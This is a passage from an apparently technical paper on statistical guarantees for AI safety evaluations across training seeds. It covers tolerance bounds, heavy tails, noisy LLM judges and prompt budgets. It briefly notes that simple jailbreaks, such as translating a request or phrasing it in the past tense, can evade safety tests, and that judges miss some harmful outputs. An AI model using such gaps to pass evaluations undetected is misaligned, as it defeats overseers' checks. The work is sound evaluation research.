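The five Llama models are therefore a poor guide to how other runs of the same recipe would score. Their scores range from 0.73 to 0.82, which shows that the seed matters, but we can be only about 2% confident that a range from five seeds covers at least 95% of runs. If one run in ten scored much worse, a sample of five seeds would include no such run 59% of the time.

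Even when a run fails, the results may not reveal the shape of the score distribution. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They interpret the low score as an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three. This is plausible, because the low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Three draws from a single normal distribution would also put two scores this close together, relative to the full range, only about 4% of the time. But one failure in three runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

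A heavy tail and a failed group differ in how the failures are spread, so telling them apart depends more on the number of failed runs than on the total number of runs. One failure gives no information about that spread, and two give a single distance. If 5% of runs fail, 20 seeds produce one failure on average and 200 produce ten. Zhao and colleagues could identify two groups because both were large. A group with 2% of runs would have contributed one or two of their 80 models.

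Existing data can't settle whether safety scores fall into separate groups or have a heavy tail. Scores do form separate groups for some abilities near the edge of what a model can learn, and the data suggest the same for misalignment under reinforcement learning. None of these samples contains a clear heavy tail, but most are too small to reveal one. Even in the sample of 59 BERT error rates described earlier, the five worst values range from 8.0% to 20.2%, which would fit either a heavy tail or a widely spread group of failed runs.

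Even when the scores don't help and the sample has only one such case, a loss spike or a sudden onset of misalignment can suggest that something distinct happened in that run. But it doesn't show how much worse the next such run could be.

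## What does a heavy tail do to the bound?

A heavy tail makes the value of Wilks's bound vary widely from one set of runs to the next, and it removes any limit on how bad the uncovered runs can be. The share of runs that the bound covers stays the same.

### Coverage is the same for every tail

Wilks's formula depends only on each run's rank, from 0 to 1, among all the runs the recipe could produce. If V is the highest rank in the sample and Q is the function that turns a rank into a score, the bound is Q(V) and its content is V. A heavy tail makes Q rise steeply as the rank approaches 1 but does not affect V.

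De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026), in *Mean-Tilted Intervals*, checked this on eight distributions, including a strongly skewed lognormal and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails on both sides. They drew 1,000 samples for each combination of distribution, sample size (50 to 1,000 values) and content (90%, 95% or 99%). Their intervals ran from the smallest value in each sample to the largest. At a nominal confidence of 95%, the intervals reached the required content in 95.3% to 100% of samples.

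The rates near 100% come from samples much larger than needed for the chosen content. With 50 values and 90% content, the exact confidence is 96.6% for every continuous distribution. The eight simulated rates ranged from 95.6% to 97.7%, about the spread that chance would produce. An alternative method interpolates between neighboring sample values to get shorter intervals, but its rate fell slightly below 95% in nine of the skewed or heavy-tailed cases.

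The simulations included no distribution with an infinite average or variance, and none with a separate group of bad values. This doesn't matter for Wilks's method, because the proof covers those distributions too.

### The value becomes unstable

The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of runs scoring above x is

Pr(S > x) = x^(−a), for x ≥ 1.

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. With a = 1, a score ten times as high is ten times as rare, and with a = 2 it is a hundred times as rare.

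Suppose a developer makes 59 runs and reports the largest score. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the 95% quantile is 1.645, and the middle 90% of such maxima lie between 1.65 and 3.13. If they follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, the 95% quantile is 20, and the middle 90% of maxima lie between about 20 and 1,150. Under either distribution, 95.0% of runs would score below the low end of the range and 99.9% below the high end. The high end is 1.5 standard deviations above the low end for the normal scores, but 57 times the low end for the Pareto scores.

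The next table shows how this depends on the exponent.

| Tail exponent | 95% quantile | Middle 90% of maxima of 59 runs | High end divided by low end | Average score of the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 to 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 to 10.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 to 34 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 to 1,150 | 57 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 400 | 408 to 1.3 million | about 3,200 | infinite |

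The ratio in the fourth column is 57^(1/a), so halving the exponent a squares the ratio. If the exponent is 1 and two developers each make 59 runs of the same recipe, there is about an 18% chance that one reports a bound more than ten times the other's. By comparison, the largest of the 1,000 lognormal maxima that Pál and Makai drew was only six times the smallest (132 versus 22).

More runs don't stabilize the maximum. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of runs roughly doubles the typical maximum, from about 86 for 59 runs to about 171 for 118. A higher-order bound is much steadier. The fourth-largest score from 153 runs is also a 95/95 bound, and its 5th and 95th percentiles are 20 and about 111. Because this bound leaves out the three worst scores, the developer should publish those as well.

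The instability does not affect a developer who sets a limit in advance and only needs a pass or a fail, because a run that exceeds the limit a thousandfold counts the same as one that exceeds it slightly. A heavy tail is a problem for anyone who uses the reported maximum itself, for example to compare two recipes, because they could easily prefer the worse recipe if its 59 runs happened to include no extreme score.

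### No limit on the average harm

A tolerance bound limits how often runs can be worse than the bound, but not how much worse they can be. The average score over all runs reflects both how frequent failures are and how bad they are. However, Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, proved that if scores have no upper limit, a developer cannot bound this average without further assumptions.

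Suppose somebody proposes a rule that turns n scores into an upper bound U and claims that, for every recipe with a finite average, U is at least that average with 95% probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short proof that such a rule is useless. For an upper bound it goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any recipe and any number m above its average. Change the recipe so that a tiny share ε of its runs get an enormous score, chosen to make the new average exactly m.
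2. A sample of n runs from the changed recipe contains none of those runs with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is close to 1. The sample then looks just like one from the original recipe.
3. The rule must give U ≥ m at least 95% of the time for the changed recipe, so it must do so almost as often for the original one. Since ε can be as small as we like, "almost as often" becomes at least 95%.
4. The number m was arbitrary, so U must be infinite at least 95% of the time, even for a recipe whose runs all score the same.

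Suppose every model trained with one recipe causes $1,000 of damage. A second recipe is the same except that one model in 100,000 causes $1 billion, which raises the average to about $11,000. A sample of 59 runs from the second recipe has a 99.94% chance of containing no such model, in which case it looks identical to a sample from the first. If the rare model caused $1 trillion, the average would be about $10 million, but the chance of missing it would be the same.

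Quantiles avoid this problem because changing the results of a tiny share of runs hardly affects them. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a tool that simulates random processes and computes guaranteed intervals. From 100 simulations of a coupon-collecting process with no known upper limit, the tool put the 30% quantile between 9 and 11, but it could only show that the average was at least 10.08. With 1,000 simulations that lower bound rose to 11.82, and there was still no upper bound. If harm has no known upper limit either, a sample can show that the average is too high but cannot show that it is low enough.

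The same problem affects the expected shortfall, which is the average score of the worst few percent of runs. Risk managers in finance, who often call it conditional value-at-risk, use it to measure how bad the bad cases are. The average of the worst 5% of runs is at least as high as the average of all runs, so any valid upper bound on the expected shortfall would also bound the overall average, which Bahadur and Savage's result rules out. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) gives the formula for the simplest case, in which a run scores x with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is at most 5%, the expected shortfall at 5% is xp/0.05. For example, if one run in 100,000 causes $1 billion of damage and the rest cause none, the expected shortfall is $200,000, although the 95% quantile is zero.

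A developer can get a finite bound by assuming something about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) bounds a quantile without restricting the distribution, but assumes a light tail to bound the expected shortfall. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also allows heavy tails if the developer can bound one of the distribution's moments, such as the average squared score.

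That limit has to come from outside the data. The corollaries of the 1956 theorem, which Chen (2023) goes through in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, show that a sample can't put an upper limit on the variance or the top end of the distribution either. Other evidence might suggest a plausible limit for a physical quantity such as a flood height, but it is hard to see where a limit on the damage done by a model from an untested seed would come from.

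### Scores between 0 and 1

Many safety scores are rates, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to them. A model can't comply with more than 100% of harmful requests, so a rare run can raise the average only a little. Romano and Wolf's *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* restricts its method to scores between 0 and 1 for this reason.

For such a score, Wilks's bound also limits the average. Suppose that a share p of runs exceeds M, and that p is at most 5%. The runs at or below M contribute at most (1 − p)M to the average, and the others contribute at most p, because none scores above 1. The average is therefore at most (1 − p)M + p, or M + p(1 − M), and since p is at most 0.05,

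average ≤ M + 0.05(1 − M).

For the 59 BERT runs, whose worst error rate was 20.2%, this gives 24.2%. The confidence is still 95%, because the inequality holds whenever the tolerance bound does.

This bound is crude, since it uses only the worst of the 59 scores, and the scores average only about 4%. The statistician Norbert Gaffke's method uses all of them. The sorted scores divide the possible runs into blocks, and the method assigns each block a random share of the runs, as in Tukey's argument. It then calculates the average score, assuming every run scores as badly as its block allows. It repeats this with many sets of random shares and takes the 95th percentile of the averages as the bound. For the BERT runs this gives about 9%, if we take the 54 lower error rates to be 3% each. Gaffke only conjectured that the method is valid. According to *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence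 interval for bounded means* (2026), Vlassis and Thomas have now proved it.

The usual textbook bound, the sample average plus a multiple of its standard error, can fail badly even for rates. Suppose that one run in 1,150 scores 1 and all others score 0. In 95% of experiments with 59 runs, every run scores 0, so the standard error and the bound are both zero. The true average is higher, so the bound is wrong 95% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level*, a set of notes on statistical tests, uses a similar construction to show that no sample size prevents this. With 10,000 runs, a failure rate of one in 195,000 produces the same 95% error rate.

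Bounding the expected shortfall of a rate takes many more runs than bounding its average. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a bound that holds for any sample size. Their method lowers the observed share of runs at or below each score by √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of runs and 1 − δ is the confidence. It then assigns the removed probability to the worst possible score, and the bound is the expected shortfall of the resulting distribution. Thomas and Learned-Miller found it significantly tighter than an earlier bound in most cases, and *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still describes their bounds as the state of the art.

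With 59 runs at 95% confidence, however, the reduction is 16 percentage points, so the pessimistic distribution gives at least 16% of runs a score of 1. The average of its worst 5% is therefore 1, the highest possible score, and the bound adds nothing to what the developer knew before training. The bound drops below 1 only with 600 or more runs.

No other method could do much better with 59 runs. If 4.9% of a recipe's runs score 1 and the rest score 0, its expected shortfall at 5% is 0.98, but 59 runs will all score 0 slightly more than 5% of the time. So even when all 59 runs score 0, a valid bound on the expected shortfall has to be at least 0.98. The 59 runs are enough for a 95/95 bound on the score, but they give the developer almost no information about the average of the worst 5%.

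The choice of method matters more with larger samples. To show that the expected shortfall is at most 0.2 when every run scores 0, Thomas and Learned-Miller's formula needs about 15,000 runs. Counting failures needs 299, because 299 clean runs limit the failure probability to 1%, and 0.01/0.05 is 0.2. The formula is loose here because it allows the same error at every score, but the observed share of runs below a given score is much more accurate near the ends of the distribution than in the middle.

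Some safety scores have no upper limit:

- the cost of the damage a model causes
- the number of people affected
- constraint violations summed over a task with no fixed length

Other scores have a limit, but it is too high to bound the average usefully. A simulated robot that takes 1,000 steps and can commit one violation per step can commit at most 1,000 violations. With a tolerance bound of ten violations covering 95% of runs, the average could still be as high as 10 + 0.05 × 990, or 59.5.

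A developer can always create a limit by capping the score, for example by counting any damage above $1 million as $1 million. This makes sense for an insurer whose payout has the same cap, but for anyone else the bound leaves out the harm they would worry about most. Taking logarithms doesn't change the coverage of the maximum, and a limit on the average logarithm is not a limit on the average cost.

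Rates have the same kind of hidden cap. A compliance rate counts every harmful answer equally, so it can't exceed 1 even if one answer leads to a disaster.

### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Extreme value theory is used to estimate scores worse than any observed. It was developed for problems such as floods, where engineers need to estimate the highest water level in a thousand years from only a hundred years of records. The method assumes that the largest observations follow a regular pattern and extends that pattern beyond the data.

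The most common version starts by choosing a high threshold u and keeping only the scores above it. The analyst then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these scores exceed u:

Pr(S − u > y, given that S > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ determines how large the excesses typically are, and the shape ξ determines how quickly they become rare. If ξ is negative, the highest possible score is u − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail decays exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy with exponent 1/ξ, and the average is infinite once ξ reaches 1. After the fit, the analyst can calculate the score that one run in 1,000 should exceed and, if ξ is below 1, the expected shortfall.

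A theorem justifies this formula. For most familiar continuous distributions, the distribution of excesses over a threshold approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. Raising it excludes more of the ordinary scores that don't follow the tail's pattern, but leaves fewer scores to fit. As with Wilks's bound, the runs must also be independent and come from the same distribution as future runs.

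The fit needs far more runs than Wilks's bound does. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of the shape ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. If a developer fits the worst six of 59 runs and the true ξ is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.6. The 95% interval would run from about −0.7, which means scores have a maximum, to 1.7, which means the average is infinite. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 225 scores above the threshold, or 2,250 runs if 10% of runs exceed it.

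Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, had enough runs to try the method because their models trained in seconds. To predict the longest training times of four standard algorithms, they trained between 506 and 16,568 models with each, varying the data and the settings. In 57% of cases, the prediction's 95% interval included the longest time actually observed.

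Logistic regression gave the worst result. Its fitted shape was 0.9, close to the point where the average becomes infinite. The predicted longest time in 1,000 trainings was 11.4 seconds, with an interval from 10.9 to 11.8, but the actual longest was 26.8. For 10,000 trainings the interval included the actual longest time, mainly because it was much wider, from 10.6 to 30.2 seconds.

Decision trees had a much lighter tail, with a shape of 0.16, and the predictions were close. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan count all five predictions as accurate, but by their own figures two narrowly missed. For 2,000 trainings, for example, the interval ended at 54.7 seconds and the longest time was 54.9 seconds.

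They also compared extreme value theory with taking the longest time among the first 94 to 261 trainings of another algorithm as the worst case. Extreme value theory came closer to the longest time in the next 1,000 to 10,000 trainings in 25 of 30 comparisons, though the observed maximum was never meant to hold for so many later runs. However, extreme value theory predicted too low a time in 22 of the 30, and underestimating the worst case is the more dangerous error for a safety score.

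The method is more practical when the observations are a single model's responses to different questions, because these are easy to collect. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer to each question in a set, then uses extreme value theory to predict the worst case among new questions.

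*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) shows how much the assumed shape of the distribution matters. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the risk of the riskiest question among up to 90,000. One method extrapolated from only the largest values in the sample, and the other assumed that all the values followed a lognormal distribution. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 questions reduced the average error, on a logarithmic scale, by about a third for the first method but only 3% for the second, because more data doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the shape.

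The error rates of training runs may be distributed in a way that defeats both methods. Suppose that 99% of a recipe's runs have error rates close to 3%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the other 1% fail completely, with error rates around 60%. A sample of 59 runs contains no failed run 55% of the time. An analyst who fits a tail to such a sample finds a light one and predicts that one run in 1,000 will exceed about 4.5%, when in fact one run in 100 has an error rate around 60%. The usual checks of the fit would not reveal the problem, because the good runs carry no information about the failed ones.

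Wilks's bound remains correct in this case. The maximum of the 59 good runs would typically be about 4.1% and would cover about 98% of all runs, more than the 95% required.

If the sample includes one failed run, the fit goes wrong in a different way. It treats that run's score of 60% as the far end of a continuous heavy tail, so it predicts scores of 10%, 20% and 40% that the recipe never produces. The theory would apply again above a threshold inside the failed group, but collecting even 50 failed runs would take about 5,000 training runs in total.

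## What if each run's score is measured with error?

A developer can only estimate a run's true score. To measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, the developer chooses some requests, samples the model's answers and decides which ones count as compliance, usually with another model as the judge. Each step adds error. Wilks's formula uses these measured scores, so the 59-run bound covers the scores that later runs would get on the same test, not those runs' true compliance rates.

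### Two levels of sampling

The developer samples runs from the recipe, then samples prompts and answers within each run. Surveys of farm animals have the same structure. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes two-stage sampling, in which a vet picks herds at random and then picks animals within each herd. Testing more animals per herd improves the estimates for the herds sampled, but the vet has to sample more herds to learn how much herds differ.

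Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the error within a run into prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions when others would have served equally well. Averaging several answers per question reduces only prediction noise. Wang points out that training with new seeds doesn't reveal data noise if every model gets the same questions. If the test happens to contain easy prompts, all 59 scores will be too low.

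Random error usually makes the maximum too high, which errs on the side of caution, because the largest of 59 noisy scores tends to come from a run whose score was raised by error. Suppose every run of a recipe complies with exactly 5% of harmful requests. The highest measured score will typically be about 7.3% with 500 prompts per run, and with 50 prompts it will be at least 12% nine times out of ten.

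The error can also go the other way. Suppose 94% of runs never comply and 6% comply with one request in 100, so that the true 95% quantile is 1%. On a test with 100 prompts, 37% of the bad runs score zero, and all 59 scores are zero about 10% of the time. The developer then reports a bound of zero, which is too low. With perfect measurements this would happen only 2.6% of the time.

Banks have a similar problem when they estimate extreme losses by simulating many market scenarios and then simulating a portfolio's value within each one. According to *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017), noise in these inner simulations biases the estimated quantile, and nobody can tell the direction of the bias without knowing something about the distribution.

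### How noisy the measurements are

In *The Instability of Safety* (December 2025), Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, which set how randomly a model picks its words. A judge model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. The share was 19.6% at temperature 1 and still 9.5% at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely word and only rounding differences should remain.

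A single answer got the same label as the majority for its prompt 92.4% of the time. The inconsistency has less effect on a score averaged over all 876 prompts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. By my calculation from these figures, the refusal rate would vary between repeated tests of one model with a standard deviation of at most 0.9 percentage points, and the worst of 59 tests would be about two points above the average. The changing answers matter more to someone worried about one dangerous request, since a user can ask again until the model complies.

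Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt. That helps classify individual prompts, but a new prompt improves the estimate of the average rate more than another answer to an old one, because it reduces both the noise from the choice of prompts and the noise from sampling answers.

Much of the apparent difference between runs can come from the test set. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.149 percentage points on the 10,000 test images, but Jordan estimated that it was only 0.033 points on the whole population of such images. The networks classified borderline images differently, more or less independently from one image to the next, so runs that did well on one half of the test set were hardly better than average on the other half.

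Splitting the prompts in half is an easy check for safety scores too. Le and Cao used it to show that their digit classifiers really differed. Jordan also found real differences after very short training, in unstable fine-tuning, and when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. Fine-tuned models facing unfamiliar jailbreaks may well resemble the last two cases.

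### Correcting for a fallible test

Suppose the developer only needs a pass or a fail for each run. Call a run bad if its true rate is above the limit, and let h be the highest probability with which the test passes a bad run. A simple correction then follows:

1. If a recipe produces bad runs with probability p, its runs fail the test with probability at least (1 − h)p.
2. The number of failed tests gives an upper bound U on the probability of failing the test, at the chosen confidence.
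3. So (1 − h)p ≤ U, which means p ≤ U/(1 − h).

With 59 clean runs, U is 4.95%. If h is 5%, the true failure probability is at most 4.95%/0.95, or about 5.2%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 62 clean runs.

The same number appears in a survey plan for a cattle disease. In *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland*, Casey-Bryars, Tratalos and colleagues (2025) planned a survey to detect the virus if it had reached 5% of herds and 30% of the animals in those herds. Testing nine animals per herd detects an infected herd with at least 95% probability, and testing 62 herds then gives 95% confidence of finding at least one infected herd.

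The size of h depends on the pass mark. If a run's true rate is barely above the limit, its measured rate will fall below the limit about half the time. So if the developer uses the limit itself as the pass mark, h is near 50%, and 59 clean runs show only that p is at most 9.9%. The pass mark has to be stricter than the limit. With a limit of 10% and 500 independent prompts, for example, passing only models with at most 38 compliant answers (7.6%) keeps h below 5%.

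False alarms can't make the bound wrong, since they only add failures, but they make a pass hard to get. If the test wrongly fails 5% of good runs, a perfect recipe has only a 5% chance of 59 clean results. Epidemiologists often correct for false alarms with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges. In the notation used here, with f for the probability that the test fails a good run, it is

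estimated p = (observed failure rate − f) / (1 − h − f).

Without false alarms, this has the same form as the bound, but it is an estimate rather than a limit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes very unstable when h + f is close to 1.

### The prompt budget

Testing for rare behaviors takes far more prompts. Suppose a run is bad if more than 0.1% of its responses are harmful. A run at that limit gives n harmless responses in a row with probability 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at n = 2,995. Testing 59 runs this way takes 176,705 responses.

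Common test sets are much smaller. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that jailbreak datasets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Even if a model refused all 500, the 95% upper limit on its compliance rate would be 0.6%.

The requirement is also strict, because none of the 177,000 responses may be harmful. A recipe has an even chance of passing only if its models produce about one harmful response in 255,000, roughly 1/250 of the limit. The developer can allow a few harmful responses per run if it collects more responses. Allowing ten per run takes about 17,000 responses per run, or a million in total. A recipe whose runs all have a rate of 0.02% would then pass about 95% of the time.

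These numbers assume that the responses are independent. For related observations, Stevenson gives a standard adjustment called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

Here b is the number of observations per group, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. For estimating an average, n observations are as informative as n/D independent ones. In Stevenson's example, surveyors ask 75 households in each village whether they still use a donated stove. With ρ = 0.2, D is 15.8, so the 75 households provide less information than five independent ones.

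Answers to the same prompt are probably more strongly correlated than neighbors' cooking habits. Larsen's figures suggest a ρ of about 0.5 or more. If ρ is 0.5, 20 answers to one prompt carry about as much information as two independent answers, and the 64,000 responses per model in the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues carry about as much as 6,100. Different prompts can also be related. In that study, 1,212 of the 3,212 prompts were made by combining 300 harmful requests with 91 templates.

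For rare behaviors, the design effect may correct too little for repeated answers to the same prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 always triggers the behavior and the others never do, extra answers to the same prompt add no information, and the developer needs 2,995 different prompts.

The correction above requires the test's errors to be independent between runs, so it works if each run gets fresh prompts but not if all runs share the same ones. Suppose 5% of a recipe's runs are bad, and the bad runs all misbehave on the same 0.1% of prompts. If each run gets its own 2,995 random prompts, all 59 runs pass 5.7% of the time. If all runs share one set of 2,995 prompts, there is a 5% chance that the set contains none of the prompts that cause misbehavior and every bad run passes, which raises the chance that all 59 pass to 9.6%. A shared set still supports a valid bound on scores for those particular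 prompts, and it makes runs easier to compare.

### More runs or more prompts?

With fewer responses per run, h is larger, but the developer can offset this with more runs. The table below shows some combinations of the two that limit the true failure probability to 5% at 95% confidence. It assumes that all responses are independent and clean and that the limit for each run is again 0.1%.

| Chance of passing a bad run (h) | Responses per run | Runs | Total responses |
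|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,603 | 60 | 276,180 |
| 5% | 2,995 | 62 | 185,690 |
| 20% | 1,609 | 74 | 119,066 |
| 50% | 693 | 119 | 82,467 |

Using more runs reduces the total number of responses needed, but a response usually takes very little compute compared with a training run. Chang and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to post-train each one-billion-parameter model, and less than two to generate and judge about 125,000 responses. At those rates, one more run takes as much compute as about two million responses, so the 60-run plan takes the least compute of any in the table. Another plan may be better if people have to write the prompts or check the answers.

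Research on nested simulation gives a different rule. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) cites a 1998 result by Lee for estimating how often a quantity exceeds a threshold. To minimize average error, the number of outer scenarios should grow with the two-thirds power of the budget, and the number of inner simulations per scenario with its cube root. With eight times the budget, the analyst would run four times as many scenarios and twice as many simulations in each. The rule differs because it counts only the inner simulations against the budget, whereas a new training run is the most expensive part of a safety evaluation experiment.

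### Judges that make the same mistake every time

Adding runs averages out random errors but not a judge's consistent ones. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the automatic judge put the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts at 0.528. Two of the researchers then labeled 400 responses by hand without seeing the judge's labels. This audit lowered the estimate to 0.278, with a 95% interval from 0.230 to 0.324. The judge had flagged 97.7% of the real non-refusals, but almost half of the responses it flagged were refusals or incoherent text.

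A maximum based on this judge's labels would probably be too high, which is safe but could reject a good recipe. Scaling the maximum down by the average correction would be risky, because the judge may be more accurate on some runs than on others. Chang and colleagues found no detectable difference in the judge's precision between pretraining datasets, but they had only about 16 labeled responses per dataset and don't treat this as evidence that the precision is the same.

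Other judges miss harmful responses, which is the more dangerous error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge recognized only about a fifth of the known defect patterns in agents carrying out transactions over several turns of conversation. On one dataset it flagged nothing. If the judge missed each harmful response at random 80% of the time, collecting five times as many responses would make up for it, or about 15,000 per run instead of 2,995. But more responses would not help if it always missed the same four kinds of defect out of five. The second case may be closer to the actual problem, since the one-fifth refers to patterns and not to single responses.

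Human labels can make a judge's errors part of the calculation. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have people label a small set of responses and use it to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad responses it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good ones it flags. A limit α on the true rate then corresponds to a limit on the judged rate of

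α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α.

If a judge flags 90% of bad responses (its TPR) and 20% of good ones (its FPR), a true limit of 10% becomes a judged limit of 27%. The method then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the judged rate, the TPR and the FPR. With 10,000 judged responses and 100 human labels, of which ten are bad, the model passes only if its judged rate is below about 20.5%. Passing is nearly impossible, since even a perfect model would average 20%. With 1,000 labels, the cutoff rises to about 24.8%. Nearly all of the margin in this example comes from uncertainty about the judge, so more judged responses would barely raise the cutoff.

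To use one set of human labels for all 59 runs, the developer must assume that the judge errs equally often on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states this assumption for comparisons between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the assumption can fail badly. Judges' accuracy on jailbreak responses depended strongly on which model had written them, and many judges did little better than guessing. Runs of one recipe should resemble each other more than those models did. But a failed run may produce text unlike any other run's, so the human labels should include responses from runs with unusual scores or text.

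### Behavior that the prompts never bring out

A test can't detect failures that its prompts never trigger. Beyer and colleagues describe common safety prompts as repetitive, short and almost entirely in English, and they think this contributes to the success of simple jailbreaks such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense. Suppose every model from a recipe answers dangerous questions when they are phrased in the past tense, and the test includes no such questions. All 59 runs will pass, and so will any others, however many more we train. For this failure h is 100%, so the bound U/(1 − h) is infinite.

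Software testers have long known this problem. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of vulnerability the testing tool can recognize. To support a claim about failures in use, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires testers to draw each input with the probability it has in real operation. Prompts sampled from actual conversations come closer to this than a list of jailbreaks does, but they contain few of the attacks a determined user would try and can't represent uses that begin only after release.

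## Has the 59-run rule worked on real training runs?

In September and October 2026, two research groups published studies that apply the 59-run minimum to trained models. One group trained detectors of made-up answers, and the other trained models that locate a smartphone in a mine. Both found training recipes that often fail despite a good average score. Neither measured whether a language model behaves safely.

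### Tolerance intervals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had used tolerance intervals on training runs a few years earlier. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend them for showing how much agents trained with the same algorithm differ. They ran DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 50 times on a simulated task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. They plotted an interval meant to cover 90% of runs with 95% confidence. They computed it separately at each time step, so fewer than 90% of runs may stay inside it from start to finish.

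The same guide shows that ten runs can mislead. On another simulated task, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly, and ten runs have about a 60% chance of including none of them. In the example, all ten runs did well, and four of the intervals that Patterson and colleagues calculated for the average were too optimistic to include its true value. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. They therefore warn against careless use of the interquartile mean, a popular average that drops the best and worst quarters of the runs, because it can leave out these failures.

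The guide explains how to calculate a tolerance interval but gives no minimum number of runs. Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, used the same kind of interval, again with 90% content and 95% confidence, on 30 DQN runs per setting. A two-sided interval needs 46 runs to meet those levels. With 30 runs, even the range from worst to best covers 90% of runs with only 82% confidence.

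### Recipe cards

Choi and colleagues want anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model to say how often its training fails. They propose adding a recipe card to the model card. It lists the recipe, the evaluation data, the limit (which they call the bar), the highest acceptable failure rate, the confidence level and the number of runs. It also records who chose these values and who accepted them for a deployment. After the runs, the publisher adds the number of failures and the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure probability. If the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate, the verdict is "established". Otherwise it is "not established", which means only that the runs haven't shown the recipe to be good enough.

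To test the idea, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine language models, with 110 million to 14.8 billion parameters, to detect made-up answers to questions. They trained each model on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples, which makes 36 recipes, and ran every recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. They scored each run by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on made-up ones. Guessing scores 0.50. A run fails if it scores below 0.70, which is the 30% error limit mentioned earlier for the BERT-base recipe, one of the 36.

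The study used a 90/90 standard, which requires showing with 90% confidence that at most 10% of runs fail. Meeting it takes at least 22 runs, and with only 22, none can fail. With 59 runs, the standard allows two failures, which give an upper bound of 8.8% on the failure rate, but not three, which give 11.0%. The study therefore applies a more lenient standard to 59 runs than 95/95, which allows no failures in 59 runs.

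Nine of the 36 recipes met the 90/90 standard. Another three had three to five failures each, too many to pass, though fewer than 10% of their runs failed. In each of the remaining 24, more than 10% of the runs failed.

### Comparing the card with ordinary averages

Researchers who repeat training usually report an average, perhaps with a standard deviation. Choi and colleagues turned several such summaries into pass rules and applied them to the same runs. The bootstrap in the third row of the table resamples the observed runs many times to estimate how much their average could vary.

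| A recipe passes if | Recipes passing on 5 runs | Recipes passing on 59 runs | Of those, recipes with over 10% failures | Share of passes with over 10% failures in held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its average is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.0% |
| its median is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.3% |
| the low end of its bootstrap averages is at least 0.70 | 25 | 27 | 15 | 45.7% |
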